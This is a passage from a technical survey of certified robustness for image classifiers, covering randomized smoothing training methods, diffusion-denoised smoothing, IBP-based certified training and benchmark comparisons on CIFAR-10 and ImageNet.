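The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius depends on how consistently that classifier labels noisy copies of an image. A network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy images poorly. Its answers may be spread over so many classes that none gets half of the votes, and CERTIFY abstains. Or it may assign almost every noisy image to the same class, such as frog, and CERTIFY then gives large radii to answers that are mostly wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares training with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without it.

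Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images, a method known as Gaussian augmentation. Whenever the network sees a training image x with label y, they add fresh Gaussian noise δ with the same σ that they will later use for certification. If F_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, training minimises the average over images and noise of

−log F_y(x + δ).

This raises the correct class's vote share.

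### SmoothAdv

Gaussian augmentation improves the vote at the training images themselves, but an attacker will move to other points nearby. Salman and colleagues therefore combined it with adversarial training, in a method called SmoothAdv. The attack has to target the smoothed classifier, whose vote counts have no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually changes no votes. They replace each vote with the network's probabilities and look for the input x′, within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, that maximises

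−log( average over δ of F_y(x′ + δ) ).

The average has no closed form for a neural network, so they estimate it from a few samples. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Draw m noise vectors, where m is between 1 and 8.
2. Starting from x, take a few PGD steps that raise −log of the mean of F_y(x′ + δ) over these m vectors.
3. Add the same m vectors to the resulting input and train the network on these noisy copies, with the correct label.

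Reusing the noise keeps the attack's objective fixed while the attack runs, and Salman and colleagues suggest that this stabilises the attack. They also tried a gradient estimate that needs only the network's outputs and is correct on average, but the resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

The smoothed loss must average the probabilities over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one candidate input and 0.5 and 0.5 at another. The mean probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the smoothed loss is 0.69 for both. Averaging the logarithms instead gives losses of 1.20 and 0.69, which makes the first candidate look much more damaging. Its loss would even exceed the 0.92 of a candidate with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, although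 that candidate does more harm to the smoothed classifier because its mean probability is lower.

The average loss is never below the smoothed loss, which is the loss of the average prediction, so it is sensible to minimise the average loss in training. An attacker who maximises the average loss, however, may only widen the gap between the two. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks of this kind and found them ineffective.

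The two losses are the same when there is only one noise sample. Salman and colleagues used one sample for all their ImageNet networks, so the position of the logarithm cannot explain their ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, they varied the number of samples, m, and larger values tended to give higher certified accuracy.

They used the same architectures and sampling settings as Cohen and colleagues and kept other changes to a minimum. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, and reported the best network for each radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. CERTIFY also abstained less often, with the rate falling from 29.5% to 5.8% for the best CIFAR-10 networks at radius 1.0.

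On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv networks was higher than the accuracy that the earlier networks kept under attack. This suggests that the gains reflect greater true robustness and not only certificates that fit the new networks more closely, apart from the small chance that some certificates are false.

More data helped mainly at small radii. Salman and colleagues pre-trained some networks on ImageNet scaled down to 32×32 pixels, and trained others on an additional 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinary network. Either change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%. At radius 2.25, pre-training left it at 16% and the unlabelled images raised it to 17%.

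Salman and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD against the base classifier and trained on the resulting images, with and without added noise. Both versions gave lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. An input that fools the base classifier may not change the majority vote over noisy copies of that input, and the smoothed classifier practically never runs the base classifier on an input without noise.

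SmoothAdv is a training heuristic and doesn't prove robustness. The certificate comes entirely from the vote that CERTIFY takes after training, so poor training can't make it false. SingleProp's unsound bound can't make a certificate false either.

### Putting the radius into the loss

Certificate regularisation adds a bound from a verifier to the training loss, and one can do the same with the smoothed radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, split the images that fail certification at a target radius into two groups. Some are misclassified, and others are classified correctly but with too small a radius. MACER has a loss term for each:

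−log F̄_y(x) + λ · max(0, T − R(x)),

where F̄ is the network's average output under noise, R(x) is the certified radius and T is slightly larger than the target. The second term applies only when the smoothed classifier is right. It has almost the same form as the envelope penalty of Liu and colleagues, which also stops once the certified distance is long enough.

Vote counts again have no usable gradient, so Zhai and colleagues compute R(x) from average probabilities. If σ = 0.5 and the average probabilities are 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for the only other class, the radius is 0.64. With T = 1, the penalty is 0.36λ.

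MACER needs no attack, and on ImageNet it took 39% less training time than adversarial training. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER can increase the average certified radius by 10–20% but makes training take more than ten times as much computation. The two statements are compatible if the second compares MACER with training without its penalty.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, avoid computing a radius at all. If the network gives the same output on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the radius is as large as the sample allows. They therefore penalise disagreement between the copies:

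average over i of [ L(F(x + δᵢ), y) + λ · L(F(x + δᵢ), F̄(x)) ],

where L is the usual classification loss. The first term is Gaussian augmentation. The second compares the output on each copy with the mean output over all copies, and it makes no use of the label. Two copies per image are enough.

In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same smoothed loss as 0.5 and 0.5, but the consistency term is 1.20 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. Jeong and Shin also object to replacing votes with probabilities, as SmoothAdv and MACER do. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every copy, all the votes agree, and 100,000 copies certify a radius of 3.81σ. MACER's formula gives the same network a radius of only 0.25σ and pushes it towards more confidence than the certificate requires.

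On CIFAR-10, one network trained with this term was more robust than those from competing methods and trained 2.7 times faster. Adding the term to SmoothAdv also raised the average certified radius from 0.785 to 0.799.

SmoothMix, which Jeong and other colleagues published in 2021, returns to adversarial examples. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe its loss as the sum of two parts,

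Gaussian-augmentation loss + η · loss on mixtures (1 − t)x + t·x̂,

where x̂ is an adversarial example made from x, t is a mixing weight and η sets the strength of the second part. Mixing blends the target outputs along with the images. The purpose is to calibrate the smoothed classifier's confidence between an image and its adversarial example.

### What these losses give up

Most papers on these methods reported progress as a higher average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that this average can be very misleading. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 76%. On a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an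 average radius of about 1.9, while one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image has an average radius of less than 1.3.

They compared networks from the different methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for σ = 0.5:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
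| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
| Easy images only | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

Every other method does better than Gaussian augmentation at the larger radii and worse on clean images. The last method, which Sun and colleagues built as a demonstration, starts with Gaussian augmentation. It then discards the training images with low vote shares, trains more often on the most robust ones, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. It achieved the highest average radius of all the methods.

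The methods achieve real gains at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but partly by sacrificing accuracy on hard images. MACER's formula suggests one way this can happen, since its robustness term is zero for images that the smoothed classifier misclassifies. Sun and colleagues warn that a face-recognition system trained this way might never learn some faces. When the sampling procedure is fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius.

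### Removing the noise first

All these methods train a new classifier for the noise. In 2020, Hadi Salman and other colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which keeps an existing classifier f and puts a denoiser D in front of it. Together they form the base classifier, f(D(x + δ)), and the certificate remains valid. One can train D to reproduce the clean image, or to make the classifier give the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. According to Hedayatnia and colleagues, the second objective, called stability loss, worked better. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) combines similar aims in a denoiser with about 10 million parameters. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on differences between the features that an image encoder extracts from the denoised and clean images.

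The first denoisers were too weak for denoised smoothing to match Gaussian augmentation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) lists a certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 of 33% for denoised smoothing and 49% for Gaussian augmentation.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels. At each level the model expects an input of the form

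√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a noisy copy x + δ by √a gives an input of this form if a = 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, for instance, a is 0.8 (provided that both methods measure pixels on the same scale). The model returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Subtracting √(1 − a) · ε̂ and dividing by √a gives the denoised image, which goes to an ordinary classifier.

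Diffusion models usually remove noise over many small steps. Carlini and colleagues use a single step, because a long sequence is slow and its errors accumulate. Their method needs no training, since both the diffusion model and the classifier can be pretrained. When Lei and colleagues reran it on ImageNet, they obtained a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 56% for SmoothAdv, and 21.2% at radius 2.0, compared with 28% for SmoothAdv.

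Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the images that the denoiser produces. Substituting the noisy copy into the formula shows that the denoised image is

x + σ · (ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimated noise therefore stays in the image, multiplied by σ. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

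Carlini and colleagues had noticed the problem and fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead draw random noise, change it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune on the resulting denoised images. This is adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise instead of the image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.2% with the off-the-shelf method, 57.0% after fine-tuning with random noise, and 62.8% with their method. Fine-tuning with random noise accounts for most of the gain, but any fine-tuning gives up part of the original method's appeal, which was that it needed no training.

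Lei and colleagues instead merge the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They first train it to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. They then fine-tune it with labels and Jeong and Shin's consistency loss. Certification is much faster because one pass through this network replaces the two passes of diffusion denoising.

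### Looking at the image several times

Standard smoothing gives the classifier one view of the input, through noise of level σ. Several noisier views can carry the same guarantee, provided that

1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … ≤ 1/σ².

Two views at noise level 1.41, for example, are as safe as one at level 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, which comes from differential privacy, to certify a diffusion model that uses the input repeatedly. The model starts from pure noise. At each of 20 steps, it estimates the image, moves the estimate slightly towards the real input and adds fresh noise. Each use of the input takes up part of the allowance 1/σ², and once that is used up, the model finishes without the input. The usual formula gives the certified radius from the vote shares.

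They tested this on 250 ImageNet images and counted those with a correct answer and any certified radius. With σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' single step scored highest, at 62.0%, compared with 60.4% for the adaptive method. With σ = 2.0, the adaptive method scored 32.0% and the single step 26.8%. Both adaptive scores come from a version that takes a majority vote over five denoised images. An earlier method, DensePure, also takes a majority vote but doesn't use the input again during denoising. It scored 31.2% at σ = 2.0, only two images fewer than the adaptive method, so there is little evidence that repeatedly using the input helps.

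### Choosing the noise for each image

The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each input breaks the proof. The theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, so it no longer applies if the attacker's change also alters σ. Earlier methods dealt with this by storing regions of constant σ as test images arrived, which made each answer depend on the images that came before.

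Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ only has to be constant near the input. If the chosen σ stays the same within a distance R₁, and the usual certificate for that σ has radius R₂, the decision is safe up to the smaller of the two. They obtain R₁ by smoothing a separate network that chooses σ by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. CERTIFY gives the radius within which this choice cannot change. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of α. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

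The network that chooses σ was trained by finding which σ gave the largest radius for each training image. On ImageNet, with a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0. Jeong and Shin's earlier variable-noise method had 55.8% and 41.0% at those radii, but it did better at radius 2.0, with 25.2% against 17.0%.

In the same experiments, however, an off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 had higher certified accuracy than the dual method at every radius tested up to 1.5, including 64.4% at radius 0.5. With σ fixed at 1.0, it was also ahead at radius 2.0. The advantage of the dual method is that one classifier covers the whole range of radii, whereas the classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0. These results favour a fixed σ when the radius that matters is known in advance.

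### Certified accuracy by radius

The table compares recent results with those from 2019. Each score is for the σ that scored highest at that radius, except in the dual method. All radii are ℓ2 distances, and α is 0.001 throughout. The numbers of test images for Sun, Mao and Vechev are inferred from the rounding of their scores.

| ImageNet | σ | Noisy copies | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
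|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser (rerun by Sun, Mao and Vechev) | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 500 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing (Sun, Mao and Vechev) | chosen per image | 10,000 | 500 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Single denoising classifier (Lei and colleagues) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
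| Fine-tuning on worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | **Radius 0.25** | **Radius 0.5** | **Radius 0.75** | **Radius 1.0** |
| Gaussian augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.12 to 1.0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 0.12 to 1.0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
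| SmoothAdv with unlabelled images (Salman and colleagues) | 0.12 to 1.0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| Single denoising classifier (Lei and colleagues) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 100,000 | 500 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 500 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The highest ImageNet scores come from the smallest sample, 100 test images. A score of 64% has a standard error of about five points on 100 images and about two points on 500. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet, where it scored 68%, 59%, 49% and 39% at the four radii. Their own method scored five to seven points higher at the first three radii and one point, or a single image, higher at the last. It leads the other rows by more than this, which suggests that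 some of that lead comes from the choice of test images or from the underlying networks.

On CIFAR-10, the newer methods have improved scores mainly at radii of 0.75 and above. At radius 0.25, SmoothAdv with unlabelled images is still ahead of both 2025 methods in the table, and at 0.5 it is about level with the better of them. It was trained on half a million extra images, which may matter more at these radii than the choice of loss or denoiser.

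## Whether the training bound must be tight, or even sound

Because a separate procedure computes the certificates after training, researchers can train against whatever bound works best, which is often not the tightest one they could compute. Training against IBP often gives higher certified accuracy than training against linear or semidefinite relaxations, even though IBP is much looser on ordinary networks.

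Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, demonstrated this on a convolutional MNIST network. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they trained the network normally, certified it with that relaxation at a range of radii, and took the area under the resulting curve. They then trained the same architecture against each relaxation and certified the result with the same relaxation at ε = 0.3.

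| Relaxation | Tightness on the ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Here hBox is a hybrid that uses IBP's bounds for unstable ReLUs and linear formulas everywhere else. CROWN-IBP is the version that never switches to IBP during training. IBP also came first in four of five further comparisons, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. The exception was a small fully connected network, on which CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points.

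All these tests used large radii, either 0.3 or 8/255. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal et al. and Zhang et al. had both obtained better results with linear bounds than with IBP. The paradox therefore mainly concerns large radii.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with a strictly tighter relaxation. On the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under IBP, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that IBP certifies, so its own best weights must do at least as well. hBox is provably strictly tighter than IBP, but training with it gave a lower certified accuracy. They conclude that gradient-based training finds worse weights when the relaxation is tighter, and they attribute this to two properties of the training loss.

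One factor is whether the bound changes continuously as training adjusts the weights. Suppose a ReLU receives x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is trained, and the network outputs the ReLU's output plus 1. When w is near zero, the ReLU can output 0, so the network's lowest possible output is 1. For w just below zero, CROWN places a flat line under the ReLU and correctly gives a lower bound of 1. For w just above zero, it uses a line of slope 1, which falls to w − 1 at x = −1, so the lower bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower bound is 1 on both sides of zero.

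The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by a small amount t, IBP's bounds are linear in t as long as no limit crosses zero. In Wong and Kolter's bound, each unstable ReLU contributes a slope u/(u − l), which is a ratio of two functions of t, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck. IBP is the only relaxation in the table with both a continuous loss and low sensitivity.

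The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since the five relaxations differ in many ways. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, starting from IBP and widening the range entering each ReLU. One version added a constant 2 at each end, which keeps the loss continuous. The others added an amount between 0 and 2 that jumped as the weights changed, which made them tighter but discontinuous. These versions differed in how often the jumps occurred but had roughly the same tightness. The continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%. The version with the rarest jumps reached 78.3%, so the benefit of extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few discontinuities. As the jumps became more frequent, certified accuracy fell to 75.6%, 68.0%, 24.9% and 11.3%, the last of which is no better than giving every image the same label.

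They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line removed one kind of jump but introduced another and loosened the bound. None of their variants outperformed IBP.

If a rough loss is the problem, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights. One version needs no gradients, so it works with non-differentiable relaxations, while another uses gradients and needs much less computation. Combined with tight relaxations, these methods outperformed the leading certified-training methods in many settings when both used the same architecture. This is good evidence that optimisation causes at least part of the paradox. But *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which cites this line of work, still describes IBP's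 intervals as the most effective approximation to train with.

### How IBP training tightens its own bound

A second explanation concerns the networks that IBP training produces. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's propagation tightness as the width of the narrowest interval containing all its outputs, divided by the width of IBP's interval. A value of 1 means IBP is exact. The small network f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) has a tightness of 0.5 at the input (1, 0), where its true range is [−0.2, 0.2] and IBP's is [−0.4, 0.4].

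For networks without ReLUs, they work out exactly when IBP loses information. If the weight matrices are W₁ and W₂, the two radii are

true radius = |W₂W₁|ε and IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|ε.

The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, which prevents cancellation. The two agree only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden units have the same sign. In the small network, x₁ reaches the output through one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1. These cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values.

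A network on which IBP is exact therefore cannot use cancellation, which severely restricts its weights. If such a network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs and none of the 100 combined weights is zero, one can in general choose only 19 of their signs freely. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, find a related condition for recurrent layers, where intervals lose no precision from step to step if the layer multiplies each state by a nonnegative number but can grow without limit if it rotates the state.

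Before training, the tightness of IBP's bound falls exponentially with network depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that IBP training raises it almost to 1 in ReLU networks too, but lowers clean accuracy. This explains why an exact verifier barely improved on IBP's bound for the networks of Gowal and colleagues. It also means that IBP's looseness on ordinary networks doesn't reliably predict how well it will perform in training. However, Mao, Müller and colleagues also found that robustness doesn't generally require high tightness, so IBP training may restrict the network more than necessary.

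In principle, the restriction need not limit what a network can represent. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

### Losses between an attack and IBP

If IBP over-restricts the network, one remedy is to apply it less strictly. The leading methods since 2022 do this by using training losses that, like SingleProp's, can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

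SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs a PGD attack to find a damaging input, places a small box around it, and applies IBP to that box instead of the whole ball. In the small network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, f equals 2x₂ and its true maximum is 0.2, at x₂ = 0.1. Suppose the small box has radius 0.02, a fifth of ε. To keep the box inside the ball, SABR centres it at x₂ = 0.08, where f is 0.16. IBP adds 4 × 0.02, which gives an upper limit of 0.24, much closer to the true maximum than the 0.4 from the whole ball. But if the attack misses the most damaging region, SABR's limit can fall below the true maximum.

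TAPS, by Mao and colleagues, divides the network instead of the ball. It uses IBP to bound the values halfway through the network, then runs a PGD attack within those bounds on the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, is the simplest. It computes the loss on a PGD example and the IBP loss separately, then mixes them:

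loss = (1 − α) · loss on the attacked input + α · IBP loss.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.4 and IBP gives an upper bound of 2.4, then α = 0.1 gives a training loss of 0.6. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.4 and 2.4, so some value of α would match it, but that value is unknown and differs between images.

In practice, α trades one kind of accuracy for another. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a closely related loss on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. As they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network was less restricted, then dropped sharply when IBP's influence became too weak for the verifier to prove much.

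These networks need a strong verifier. In results that Kaulen and colleagues collected for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the test images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. But complete verification takes a lot of computing time. For one set of SABR networks, it took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 227 hours and left the comparison between configurations unchanged.

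### Results from a common evaluation

Published comparisons between these methods had used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev therefore built a benchmark, CTBench, which trains the same seven-layer convolutional network with every method, tunes each method systematically and certifies the results with the same complete verifier. They also fixed errors in how earlier code had normalised the units' values during training. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and the 2026 results of Melis and colleagues, who used the same architecture but a different complete verifier. "Attacked" means accuracy under attack.

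| Training method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: attacked | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: attacked | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
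| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros for adversarial training are estimates, based on the verifier's failure to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

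At 2/255, giving up soundness clearly helped. MTL-IBP exceeded IBP by more than eight percentage points in certified accuracy and eleven in clean accuracy. CTBench also found that at small radii, networks with lower propagation tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. The IBP bound was used in training these networks, but it could be used to prove very little about them.

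At 8/255, IBP and the unsound losses had almost the same certified accuracy, though the unsound losses preserved more clean accuracy. The relationship with propagation tightness also became unclear. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best published method had reduced IBP's certified error by 8.15%. After CTBench tuned both, the reduction was only 2.48%.

The methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, there were 452 of the 10,000 test images on which none of six networks, trained in different ways, could be certified. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of such images would have been close to zero.

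The plateau at 8/255 may be specific to ReLU networks trained with IBP. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, whose specialised architecture limits how fast its scores can change with the input. That is more than four points above every method in the table. SortNet's clean accuracy was 54.84%. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy was only 56.94%.

### Learning from a robust teacher

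AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP with distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The loss is

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · IBP loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student therefore has to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

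With ordinary labels, a network can always reduce its loss on an attacked image by increasing the correct class's margin, but the teacher provides a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the best margin is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother. The first term of AD-CERT's loss is no longer even a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is further from a sound bound than MTL-IBP is.

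AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at both radii, but it leads MTL-IBP by less than one point. Melis and colleagues also compared it with CC-DIST, an earlier method that trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy at 2/255 and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. But CC-DIST's original paper reported 64.60%, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the gap.

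### How tuning changes the ranking

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one network per method is misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They tried 300 configurations per method on each benchmark, tuning settings that earlier work had usually left fixed. The table compares CTBench's networks at 2/255 with similar ones from the new fronts, giving clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

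| Training method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

In CTBench, MTL-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR. After retuning, SABR had higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy, so their ranking depends on which measure matters more. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four of certified accuracy, partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which later work had dropped. A sound and fairly tight bound is therefore more competitive than it appeared in CTBench, but SABR and MTL-IBP are still ahead at this radius.

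At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and the differences were modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii has improved only marginally since the first IBP methods.

The percentages in both tables are probably too high as estimates of accuracy on new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they repeated the search at 2/255 using images held out from the training set, every front was worse. Differences of half a point between methods therefore mean little.

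### Leaving training alone and improving the verifier

All these methods sacrifice clean accuracy to make a network easier to verify. The opposite strategy is to leave an adversarially trained network unchanged and build a verifier tight enough to certify it.

The second semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was an early success for this approach. It rests on the observation that a ReLU with input h and output z satisfies three conditions,

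z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0.

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or h, and the first two make it the larger of the two. These conditions involve products of at most two variables, however many layers the network has, so one can relax them to a semidefinite program in the same way as MAXCUT.

The semidefinite relaxation captures relationships between units that linear relaxations miss. The small network's two hidden units are relu(x₁ + x₂) and relu(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ and x₂ each range from −ε to ε, the sum of the two outputs is at most 2ε. The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately and gives a bound of 3ε. The semidefinite relaxation accounts for both units' dependence on the same x₁ and x₂, and gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in networks with random weights, the semidefinite bound's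 advantage grows with the square root of the network's dimensions.

PGD caused errors on 9% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 when applied to an adversarially trained MNIST network with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. The semidefinite relaxation proved that the error could not exceed 18%, whereas the linear relaxation gave no useful bound. Many of the uncertified images may not be robust, since PGD reduced their margins to 1.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for the certified images. The obstacle to using the semidefinite relaxation was the amount of computation it required.

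*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) reduces the computation that semidefinite relaxation requires. For an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, the semidefinite program needs a matrix of 986 rows and columns, with almost a million entries. Chiu and Zhang write this matrix as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and its transpose. Ten columns were enough in their experiments, which leaves about 10,000 numbers to find. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so an optimiser might stop at a suboptimal solution. This cannot produce a false certificate, because they compute the bound from the dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound. If the bound is too loose, they add a column and continue.

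Their main test used an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and considered perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.0:
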